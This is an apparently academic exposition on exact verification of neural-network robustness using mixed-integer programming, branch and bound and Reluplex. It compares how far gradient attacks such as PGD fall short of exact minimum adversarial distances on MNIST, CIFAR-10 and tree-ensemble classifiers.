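The original input is $x = 0$ and the radius is 1. Unlike a pixel, this input can be negative, so the attacker can choose any value from $-1$ to 1.

At $x = 0$ the ReLU is inactive, the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero. PGD started there never moves, so the attack fails. A random start helps only if it lands above 0.6, where the ReLU is active. That region covers 0.4 of the range's length of 2, so a uniform random start succeeds one time in five. Ten random starts all fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

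As in the earlier one-pixel network, this is a flat region and not a saturated loss, so rescaling the logits wouldn't help PGD.

For the MIP, the input to the ReLU is $s = x' - 0.6$, which ranges from $l = -1.6$ to $u = 0.4$. The full program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & 1 - 4y \\
\text{subject to} \quad & -1 \le x' \le 1, \\
& y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x' - 0.6, \\
& y \le 0.4\,a, \quad y \le x' - 0.6 + 1.6(1 - a), \\
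& a \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If $a = 0$, then $y = 0$, $x'$ is at most 0.6, and the margin is 1. If $a = 1$, then $y = x' - 0.6$ and $x'$ lies between 0.6 and 1. The margin is then $1 - 4(x' - 0.6)$, which reaches its minimum of $-0.6$ at $x' = 1$. The solver returns $x' = 1$, and running the network on that input confirms the misclassification.

Setting the margin to zero in the second case gives $x' = 0.85$. Moving in the negative direction never activates the ReLU, so no closer input reaches a margin of zero, and the minimum distortion is 0.85.

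At a smaller radius of 0.8, the bounds become $l = -1.4$ and $u = 0.2$. The margin is still 1 when $a = 0$, and its lowest value when $a = 1$ is $1 - 4 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. Both are positive, so the network is robust at this radius.

PGD started at zero doesn't move at either radius and returns a margin of 1 both times. That margin is correct at a radius of 0.8 but wrong at a radius of 1, and there is no way to tell this from the attack's output.

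### Branch and bound

With one undecided ReLU, we can try both values of $a$. With 100 undecided ReLUs, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, too many to try one by one. MIP solvers avoid trying most of them with a method called branch and bound.

The method starts by letting each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun et al., 2025) calls this the continuous relaxation. It turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve because any local minimum is also global. The relaxed problem allows every solution the original allows and more, so its lowest margin can't be above the true one.

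For a single ReLU, the relaxation replaces the bent line $y = \max(s, 0)$ with the triangle above it. The top edge of the triangle is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$:

$$y \le \frac{u(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe the general method. To answer the feasibility question, it works as follows:

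1. Solve the relaxed problem. If its lowest margin is positive, no adversarial example exists in this case, so discard it.
2. Otherwise, run the real network on some allowed input, such as the one the relaxed problem produced. If the margin is negative, stop, because this is an adversarial example.
3. If neither happens, choose an undecided ReLU and split the case in two, one with the ReLU inactive and one with it active.
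4. Repeat for each remaining case. If none remain, the input is robust.

The procedure must end, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the relaxed answer is exact.

The one-ReLU example needs no splitting, since its relaxed problem already gives the right answer. A second invented network, with two ReLUs, does need it. Its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.2 + 2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x + 0.5),$$

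and the input again ranges from $-1$ to 1. The true lowest margin is 0.2, so the network is robust. The relaxed problem gives $-0.3$, at $x' = 0$. The real margin at that point is 0.2, so the solver has neither a proof nor an adversarial example.

It therefore splits on the second ReLU. If this ReLU is inactive, $x'$ is at most $-0.5$, so the first ReLU is inactive too and the margin is 1.2. If it is active, the margin is $0.2 + 2(y_1 - x')$, where $y_1$ is the output of the first ReLU. Since $y_1 \ge x'$, the margin is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof without splitting on the first ReLU.

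Splitting the input range also works. If we cut it at zero, the first ReLU is inactive in the left half and active in the right half, and the relaxed margin is 0.2 in both. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input works well for small networks with few inputs but often fails for image classifiers, which have thousands of pixels. For those, they split on ReLUs instead and choose each one by quickly estimating how much the split would raise the lower bound.

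### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an earlier complete verifier, approached the same problem from formal logic. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into an active and an inactive case.

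Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between $-2$ and 2 and the output

$$-\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, -x_1 - x_2).$$

The task is to prove that the output is always above $-5$, so Reluplex looks for inputs that bring it down to $-5$. It first sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, although both ReLUs still have an input of zero. It then corrects the second ReLU's input to 4, which requires $x_1 = x_2 = -2$. But this gives the first ReLU an input of $-4$, which doesn't match its output of 1. No further correction can succeed, because one of the ReLUs always outputs zero and the other can't output more than 4.

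Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Reluplex proved several safety properties, for instance that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It also proved that small perturbations of certain inputs don't change the advice.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than the triangle, requiring only that $y$ be at most $u$. Newer verifiers such as $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which Troxell and colleagues tested in 2026, are also based on branch and bound.

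### Tightening the bounds

The encoding needs values for $l$ and $u$ before the search can start. The quickest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which assumes that each input to a unit can take its worst value independently of the others. If a unit computes $s = b + \sum_j w_j v_j$ and each $v_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the upper bound is

$$u = b + \sum_j \big( \max(w_j, 0)\, u_j + \min(w_j, 0)\, l_j \big).$$

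Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the lower bound. These bounds are exact in the first layer, because an attacker can change each pixel independently. In later layers they can be very loose, because the method ignores how the units depend on each other. In the network with two ReLUs, interval arithmetic allows the first ReLU to output 0 while the second outputs 1.5, although no input produces both. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a lowest margin of $-1.8$, compared with $-0.3$ from the linear program and a true value of 0.2.

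Linear programming gives tighter bounds on each unit. It maximises and then minimises $s$ subject to the relaxed constraints from all the earlier layers. This takes up to two linear programs for each unit, so it is much slower.

Many units do not need a binary variable. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is active for every allowed image, so the encoding can use $y = s$. If $u \le 0$, the unit is always inactive, so $y = 0$. Units of either kind are called *stable*. In the one-ReLU example, a radius of 0.5 would keep $s$ at or below $-0.1$, so the ReLU would be stably inactive and the margin would be 1 throughout the ball, with no search required.

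Tjeng and colleagues use this fact to save computation in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. They first compute interval bounds for every unit, then use linear programming only on units whose sign is still undecided, because a tighter bound wouldn't change the encoding of a stable unit. When they skipped the interval step and used linear programming for every unit, the search was the same size, but computing the bounds took about twice as long.

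The table shows how many ReLUs remained undecided for five of their MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. Certified training trains a network to reduce a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss. A node is one linear program solved during the search, and zero nodes means the bounds gave the answer for the image without branching.

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs, average | Nodes, average | Nodes, median |
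|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 8 | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 2 | 0 |
| Small convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 0 |
| Two hidden layers, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 87 | 0 |
| One hidden layer, a different certified training | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 39 |

The small convolutional network with certified training had 121 undecided ReLUs on average, which allows $2^{121}$ combinations. Yet the solver explored about two nodes per image on average, and none for more than 95% of the images. The PGD-trained network with the same design had more than four times as many undecided ReLUs and required hundreds of times as many nodes. Tjeng and colleagues stopped each search after 20 minutes, so the averages for the hardest networks are too low.

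Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the computation this encoding requires grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. That is the worst case, and the number alone doesn't predict how hard a given network will be. The large convolutional network had almost six times as many undecided ReLUs as the network with two hidden layers, but needed about a tenth as many nodes. Justin and colleagues likewise note that, for MIP in general, how closely the relaxation matches the original problem is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of variables.

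Two further tests on the small certified network show how much the bounds matter. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds for all possible images instead of only those in the $\epsilon$-ball, the average number of nodes rose from about two to 650. When they replaced $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $|l|$ and $|u|$, it rose to 1,279.

The one-ReLU example shows why symmetric bounds do so badly. At a radius of 0.8, the correct bounds are $-1.4$ and 0.2, and the relaxed problem gives the exact lowest margin, 0.2. With bounds of $-1.4$ and 1.4, the relaxed problem allows $y$ to reach 0.8, which gives a margin of $-2.2$. The solver then has to split the ReLU to prove that the margin is positive, which it could have proved without splitting if it had used the tighter bounds.

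### Why vanishing gradients do no harm

The program works with the logits, without a softmax or a loss, so a saturated loss can't affect it. Rescaling the logits therefore doesn't change the answer to the feasibility question, except possibly through rounding errors in the solver.

A flat region doesn't stop the solver's search. When PGD starts at an input where a ReLU is inactive, its gradient reflects only the inactive case. The solver must also rule out the active case before declaring the input robust. Bunel and colleagues point out that gradient descent provides no way to tell whether the point where it stops is the global minimum. Branch and bound can establish this because each lower bound covers every input in its case. These bounds also protect it from large but misleading gradients.

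The solver does use slopes, but only those of its linear programs, where a slope can't lead it to a false minimum. Bunel and colleagues discuss two verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, that also use the network's gradients to decide where to split. A useless gradient could make them split in a bad place and slow the search, but it couldn't make them certify a vulnerable input as robust.

Some flat regions are truly robust. Troxell and colleagues build networks with this property to test whether verifiers give the right answers. For one input $x$, their first layers compute

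$$t + \max(0, \alpha - x) + \max(0, x - \beta),$$

which equals the constant $t$ whenever $x$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the whole ball lies in that range, nothing the attacker does can affect the rest of the network, however large it is. As long as the network classifies $t$ correctly, it is robust. A gradient attack would get a zero gradient here, just as it does at the start of the one-ReLU example at radius 1. A complete verifier can tell which of the two networks is robust.

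### Models with no useful gradient anywhere

The same method works on models that have no useful gradient at any input. In a binarised neural network, every weight is $-1$ or 1 and every hidden unit outputs 1 if its input is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise. The outputs therefore change only in jumps. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, encode each unit with a binary variable $h$ and two constraints:

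$$s \le u\,h, \qquad s \ge l(1 - h).$$

If $h = 1$, $s$ must be at least zero, and if $h = 0$, $s$ must be at most zero. The unit's output is $2h - 1$. The solver maximises the logit of a chosen wrong class minus the logit of the predicted class.

A gradient attack on such a network has to use a smooth substitute for the jumps. Khalil and colleagues plotted the outputs of a small binarised network and its smooth version as one input varied, and the two differed significantly. The MIP avoids this problem because it describes the real network. But the MIP could handle only small networks and radii, so the researchers developed a faster method, IProp, which works backwards from the last hidden layer and solves a small MIP for each layer. IProp can find adversarial examples, but when it finds none, one may still exist.

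Tree ensembles are another important case. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below 2, until it reaches a leaf with a numerical value. An ensemble adds up the values from many trees, and the sign of the total gives the class. A small change to a feature has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero except at the thresholds.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use one binary variable for each question and one variable for each leaf. Their constraints ensure that the answers are consistent, each tree reaches exactly one leaf, the leaf matches the answers, and the total has the opposite sign to the original total. The solver minimises the distance to the original input. Unlike the ReLU encoding, this one needs no bounds $l$ and $u$.

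Their example is a single tree with two features:

| First feature | Second feature | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any | $-2$ |
| From 1 to just below 2 | Any | 1 |
| 2 or more | Below 1 | $-1$ |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | 2 |

The original input is $(0, 3)$, which reaches the first leaf and gets a value of $-2$. Let $p_0$ be 1 if the first feature is below 2, $p_1$ be 1 if it is below 1, and $p_2$ be 1 if the second feature is below 1. Each of these variables is otherwise 0. An input below 1 is also below 2, so the program needs the constraint $p_1 \le p_0$. The squared Euclidean distance to the nearest input with a given set of answers is

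$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2.$$

Two leaves have a positive value. Reaching the second leaf requires $p_0 = 1$ and $p_1 = p_2 = 0$, at a squared distance of 1. Reaching the fourth requires all three variables to be 0, at a squared distance of 4. The solver therefore raises the first feature from 0 to 1, which changes the class. Gradients could not have been used to find this change, because the tree's output is constant around the original input.

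Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, measuring the smallest change needed to fool each one on 100 images. The two kinds of tree ensemble they tested, boosted trees and random forests, misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary test images but were the least robust models under all four distance measures. Even linear classifiers were harder to fool than the tree ensembles, and this comparison is reliable because the solver computed exact distances for both.

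A kernel machine appeared to be the most robust of the original models, but its distances and the neural network's both came from heuristic attacks. These distances are only upper bounds on the true minimum distortion, so both models may be less robust than they appeared.

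## When exact answers are available, how far off were the attacks?

On most of the networks that researchers have verified exactly, the best attacks came close to the true answer. They did worse at large radii, and single attacks did much worse than several combined. The largest error was on a network that no solver had verified, where a different kind of attack showed that PGD, even with 10,000 random starts, had overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 50 percentage points.

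### The comparisons

One way to check an attack is to fix the radius and compare the number of images it breaks with the number that have an adversarial example within that radius. Tjeng and colleagues did this for PGD on several MNIST networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used the same MIP encoding and ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starts. It counted an image as vulnerable if the solvers ran out of time, so its "exact" error is an upper limit on the true error.

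The other way is to compare distances. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to check seven attacks at once. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) found exact distances from the geometry of the network, without MIP.

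Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, compared standard attacks with a new attack of their own. They had no exact answers, and the new attack gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

| Source | Network | Attack | Measure | Attack's value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST, radius 0.1 | PGD | Adversarial error | 4.11% | 4.38% |
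| | MNIST, radius 0.2 | PGD | Adversarial error | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| | MNIST, radius 0.3 | PGD | Adversarial error | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| | MNIST, radius 0.4 | PGD | Adversarial error | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST, radius 0.4 | PGD | Adversarial error | 10.34% | At most 14.88% |
| Carlini, Katz and colleagues | MNIST, ordinary training | Carlini and Wagner | Average distance | 0.042 | 0.038 |
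| | MNIST, adversarial training | Carlini and Wagner | Average distance | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Marro and Lombardi | Nine MNIST networks | Seven combined | Average distance (exact = 100) | 104.1 | 100 |
| | Nine CIFAR-10 networks | Seven combined | Average distance (exact = 100) | 102.2 | 100 |
| Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein | Traffic signs | Carlini and Wagner | Images with a distance at least 10% too large | 18.5% | 0% |
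| Croce, Rauber and Hein | MNIST, Euclidean radius 2 | Best of PGD, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner | Robust accuracy | 53.6% | At most 3.2% |

Every error in the table makes the network look more robust than it is.

### Why PGD missed more at larger radii

The first four networks in the table have the same design, and each received certified training for the radius at which Tjeng and colleagues tested it. The gap between PGD and the exact value grows from 0.27 percentage points at a radius of 0.1 to 9.76 points at 0.4.

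These gaps understate how often PGD failed, because adversarial error includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. At a radius of 0.4, the network got 26.13% of unperturbed images wrong. Another 22.85% were correctly classified but vulnerable, and PGD missed 43% of those. At radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it missed 11%, 18% and 21% of such images.

Larger networks show similar errors, although the solver ran out of time on a few images. On a network with 48,064 ReLUs at a radius of 0.3, PGD missed about a third of the vulnerable images. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, it missed at least 15%.

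To see which images PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues then sorted the vulnerable images by minimum adversarial distortion and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that minimum approached the radius.

They explain this with basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it, so a random start succeeds if it lands in any such basin. When the minimum distortion is far below the radius, adversarial examples usually fill more of the ball and their basins are larger. When it is just below the radius, the adversarial examples may occupy only a small pocket near the edge.

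The earlier network with one input and one ReLU behaves this way. Its minimum distortion is 0.85, and PGD succeeds only from starting points above 0.6. The share of starting points above 0.6 is 35% at a radius of 2 but only 15% at a radius of 0.86.

For images with the same minimum distortion, PGD did better on networks trained for a smaller radius, as long as the distortion was well below that radius. The growing gap could therefore come from the larger radius, the different training, or both.

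Gowal and colleagues better isolate the effect of the radius. They trained a network for a radius of 0.4 and tested it at three radii. It appears to be the same network each time, since its error on unperturbed images is always 1.66%.

| Radius | Error found by PGD | Upper limit on the true error | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 0.58 points |
| 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 1.93 points |
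| 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 4.54 points |

The largest possible gap grows with the radius here too. Some of that growth may come from images the solver left undecided, which are probably more common at larger radii.

Gowal and colleagues also show one image on which PGD failed, a handwritten 8 classified by a small convolutional network that seemed robust. At a radius of 0.1, the worst perturbation PGD found in ten runs still left the image classified as an 8. An exhaustive search found another perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify it as a 2. They explain that PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation, even on a small network, but they don't examine why it failed here.

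None of this requires a zero gradient. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that as many images as possible have a minimum distortion just below the radius.

### How close the combined attacks came

Marro and Lombardi made the largest of these comparisons. They trained 18 small networks with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They used three designs for each dataset and trained each design in three ways: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and a form of adversarial training that makes networks easier to verify.

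They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 images from each dataset and kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found. They then used the MIP solver to find the closest one that exists. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time. They published the results as the UG100 dataset, which researchers can use to compare the distances a new attack finds with the true ones.

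The combined attacks overestimated the distance by 4.09% on average for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. The error was smaller than one brightness level out of 255 for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. These averages exclude the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver didn't prove its answer was the closest. The attacks may have done worse on those images.

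Individual attacks did much worse, as the table of average overestimates shows. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an adversarial example and follows the class boundary towards the original image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven combined | 4% | 2% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 18% | 11% |
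| Brendel and Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

The seventh attack, an older relative of PGD, did about as well as PGD. DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST, so an evaluator could not have known in advance which attack to choose. An attack that is poor on average can still improve a combination of attacks. Removing the Brendel and Bethge attack from the MNIST set raised the combined error from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack.

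An error in distance changes the measured robust accuracy only for images whose minimum distortion is near the radius. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, then at a radius of 0.1 it misses only the images whose true minimum distortion is between about 0.096 and 0.1. If it overestimates by 11%, the range is about 0.09 to 0.1. The effect on robust accuracy depends on how many images are in that range. This fits the earlier finding that PGD mostly misses images whose minimum distortion is close to the radius.

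For all six designs, the combined attacks overestimated robustness more for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. The largest overestimate was 8.76% with adversarial training and 4.52% without it. Comparing the two networks using only attacks would therefore slightly exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training.

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack can be useful even if its distances are too large, as long as the error is predictable. In their data, a straight line fitted to the attacks' distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. An evaluator could use such a line to correct an attack's results.

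But rare large errors are harder to predict. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, a correction designed to cover 99% of images covered only about 90% of new ones. The evaluator also needs some exact answers to fit the line, and a line fitted to networks with usable gradients would not help on a network that masks its gradients. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other defended models.

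### When the search heads the wrong way

Carlini, Katz and colleagues looked more closely at why an attack fell short. Their network had three layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They attacked ten images towards each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 90 attacks. Reluplex finished on 38 of these for the ordinary network and 81 for an adversarially trained version.

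Where exact answers were available, Carlini and Wagner's attack came within about 12% of the minimum distance on average, for both networks. On individual images, though, the true minimum was often 30% or 40% closer than the attack found. If the attack had a large error on an image for one wrong class, it often had large errors for the others too.

In the most extreme cases, the attack first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then ended at a more distant one. When the researchers started the search a small step towards the closest example, the attack found it. Starting with a random step didn't help much.

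The gradient was usable but led this attack to a local optimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A saturated softmax can't explain the result, because the attack uses the logits. A flat region doesn't fit either, because the attack was moving.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues take the small average error as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD. But the conjecture compares gradient-based attacks only with one another, and the exact results show that such an attack can miss a much closer adversarial example.

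The same experiment tested whether adversarial training works. For 35 attacks, Reluplex found the exact minimum distance on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone would have given a similar factor, 4.3, because it overestimated both distances by about the same proportion.

An inaccurate attack can still give a fair comparison of two networks if it is equally inaccurate on both. Ordinary PGD was not equally inaccurate on Lee and Chandrakasan's networks of different widths, so it greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

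### Failure inside a single linear region

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein used the linear regions of a ReLU network to find exact distances from images to the nearest change in predicted class. They calculated two distances from each image, one to the edge of its linear region and one to the nearest point where the predicted class would change if the network were linear everywhere. If the second distance is shorter, that point lies inside the region, so the second distance is exact.

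Ordinary training makes the regions too small for this method to work often. It gave an exact answer for 1.12% of the test images on an ordinarily trained traffic-sign network with one hidden layer. Training the network to have larger regions raised the share to 99.97%. Exact answers were available for 12,596 of the 12,630 images in the comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The attack's distance was at least 10% too large for 18.5% of those images and at least 20% too large for 9.1%. The largest error was 235%. The attack also took about 16,300 seconds, while the exact method took 1,700.

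These errors are surprising because the closest adversarial example was always in the same linear region as the image. The gradients of the logits at the image therefore contained all the information needed to find that example, so flat regions or misleading gradients near the image cannot explain the errors.

The attack may have taken steps that were too large and left the region, or moved towards the wrong class with the highest logit when another class was closer. Part of the gap could also arise because the published formula for the exact distance does not require pixels to stay in the valid range, and an attack that keeps them there may need a larger perturbation.

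### A network that defeated several attacks

Croce, Rauber and Hein built an attack that uses linear regions. It starts from a training image of another class, moves in a straight line towards the image under attack, and stops just before the predicted class changes. It then picks a random point nearby and finds the closest adversarial example in that point's linear region, which is much easier than searching the whole network. If this example is closer than the best one so far, the attack continues from there. Checking every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many, so the attack checks up to 500 from each starting image.

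They tested it on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against maximum-norm perturbations. They measured perturbations by Euclidean distance instead, so their results don't contradict Mądry and colleagues' claims. The table shows the network's accuracy on 500 test images.

| Euclidean radius | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | Linear-region attack |
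|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is an exact comparison because an attack that breaks every image proves, without a verifier, that the true robust accuracy is zero. At a radius of 3, Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by 46.8 points and DeepFool by 84.8.

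Combining attacks can also overestimate robustness. Other researchers had tested the same network with eleven attacks and kept the best result for each image, which left 35% accuracy at a radius of 1.5. The linear-region attack alone lowered it to 25.8%. Marro and Lombardi's combined attacks were accurate on the networks they tested, but a combination can still fail badly on a network where all of its attacks perform poorly.

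Croce, Rauber and Hein note that gradient attacks using Euclidean distance do especially badly on networks trained against maximum-norm perturbations, but they don't establish why. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool both use the logits, so softmax saturation can't be the main cause. PGD improved greatly with more random starts, which suggests that most starting points didn't lead to useful adversarial examples. The linear-region attack avoids this problem because it starts at an image of another class and moves towards the original image.

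The failure did not occur on every network. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average than the new attack, and both always came within two points of the best result.

### Binarised networks

The true gradient of a binarised network is zero except where the network's output jumps, so PGD can't move from any starting point unless it uses a substitute gradient.

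Random starts turn PGD into random guessing. Suppose a network takes one pixel as input and has one unit, whose output jumps at 0.55 and changes the predicted class. For an image at 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, one random start in four lands above 0.55 and is already an adversarial example. The gradient doesn't help find it, whereas in the earlier one-pixel ReLU network the gradient led from the starting point to an adversarial example. With hundreds of pixels, random guessing usually has almost no chance of finding one.

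Khalil and colleagues' mixed-integer program (MIP) gives exact answers for small binarised networks. When PGD uses the true gradient, its result differs from the exact one only because of flat regions. When it uses a substitute gradient, the difference also depends on how well the substitute matches the real network.

Networks with binary weights but ordinary units can still have useful gradients in their logits. Rescaling the logits of Gupta and Ajanthan's binary network reduced its accuracy under PGD to zero. Zero is the exact robust accuracy, so saturation had caused the entire overestimate.

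### How to separate the causes

Every way an attack can fail contributes to the gap between its result and the exact answer. To measure how much of the gap comes from vanishing gradients, an evaluator can run several attacks on the same images, changing one thing at a time, and finish with a complete verifier. All the attacks should use the same radius, and the same starting points unless the evaluator is testing those.

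| Run | Likely reason that earlier runs missed the images it breaks |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | First run |
| The same attack in 64-bit arithmetic | Rounding, including a saturated loss |
| PGD with the margin loss | Saturation too severe for 64-bit arithmetic, or a poor choice of wrong class |
| The same attack with more steps and random starts | Too short a search, or bad starting points |
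| The same attack with substitute slopes | Units with no useful slope |
| Complete verifier | Remaining flat regions and local optima |

Suppose the first run breaks 300 of 1,000 images. Two more runs, which change the precision and the loss, break another 150, more steps and starts break 20 more, and the verifier finds a further 30 that are vulnerable. The true robust accuracy is 50%, but the first attack measured 70%. Changing the precision and the loss accounts for 15 of the 20 points. The evaluator should count image by image, because a later attack can miss an image that an earlier one broke. The order of the changes also matters, because an image that two changes could each have broken counts towards whichever came first.

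The shorter test compares only cross-entropy PGD, margin-loss PGD and the exact value. It is less precise when there are many classes, because the two losses weight the wrong classes differently and the attacks can therefore take different paths even without saturation.

With two classes, the gradients of the two losses have the same signs in exact arithmetic, so PGD takes the same steps with either loss. If PGD starts from the same points and the results still differ, the cause must be rounding.

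At a radius of 8/255, the margin loss reduced the accuracy of one two-class ballot classifier, the ResNet-20 trained on the harder set, to 0%. Accuracy can't go lower, so that figure is exact, and rounding must account for essentially all of the 30.4-point error under cross-entropy. For another, the SimpleCNN trained on the easier set, saturation caused an error of about 42 points at 64/255, but a verifier would be needed to determine how much of the 58.4% accuracy left under the margin loss is real robustness.

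Among networks where a solver found the exact answer, the test on Lee and Chandrakasan's MNIST network comes closest to fully separating the causes of PGD's error. Their repairs removed about a third of that error, but the repairs addressed near-zero loss and missing slopes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Tjeng and colleagues report only one version of PGD, so we can't separate the causes of the gaps they found. UG100 is more useful because it has results from both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same images, along with the exact distances. But the two attacks use different search methods as well as different losses, so the losses alone may not explain a difference in their results.

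Saturation is unlikely to be the main problem in UG100. On MNIST, PGD came closer to the true distance than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which avoids the softmax. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack came closer, but those networks classified at most 56% of the test images correctly, so they are unlikely to have the very large margins that come from fitting an easy task almost perfectly. The models and images are public, so anyone could test this by running PGD with the margin loss.

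## How far can exact verification itself be trusted?

The exact answers that revealed the attacks' errors came from small networks and from networks whose training had made them easier to verify. On other networks, the solver often runs out of time. Even a finished proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, which can differ from the program people run. It also covers only the images and perturbations tested.

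### Why some networks take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust around one image is NP-hard, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. One of these is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns such formulas into ReLU networks. Each input stands for one variable, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every such formula quickly.

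NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image for the network with certified training and 135.74 seconds for the one with PGD training. The PGD-trained network had more undecided ReLUs, and the solver also had to consider more wrong classes for it. Before the search began, the bounds ruled out an average of only 3.14 of the nine wrong classes for that network, compared with 6.57 for the one with certified training.

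With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver settled every test image for the first network. It left 3% of the images unsettled for the second network, so that network's adversarial error lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. The range was much wider for a network with only 500 ReLUs, of which about 298 were undecided. Its adversarial error lies between 14.36% and 30.81%, so its robust accuracy could be from 69.19% to 85.64%.

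That small network also had certified training, but with a different relaxation, based on semidefinite programming, which accounts for how units vary together. The solver's own bounds leave out much of this information and didn't rule out a single wrong class. The verifier that matched the training proved robustness for 372 images on which the solver had run out of time. Adding those proofs would lower the upper limit on the error to 27.09%.

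Certified training makes a network easier to verify because its loss depends on the bounds for each unit. Narrower bounds lower the loss and leave fewer ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative. Ordinary and PGD training evaluate the network only at individual images, so they don't reward narrow bounds. A network suspected of gradient masking is often harder to verify than one with certified training, which already comes with a guarantee for many images. Usually the only evidence that the suspect network is robust is a failed attack, so exact verification would be more useful there.

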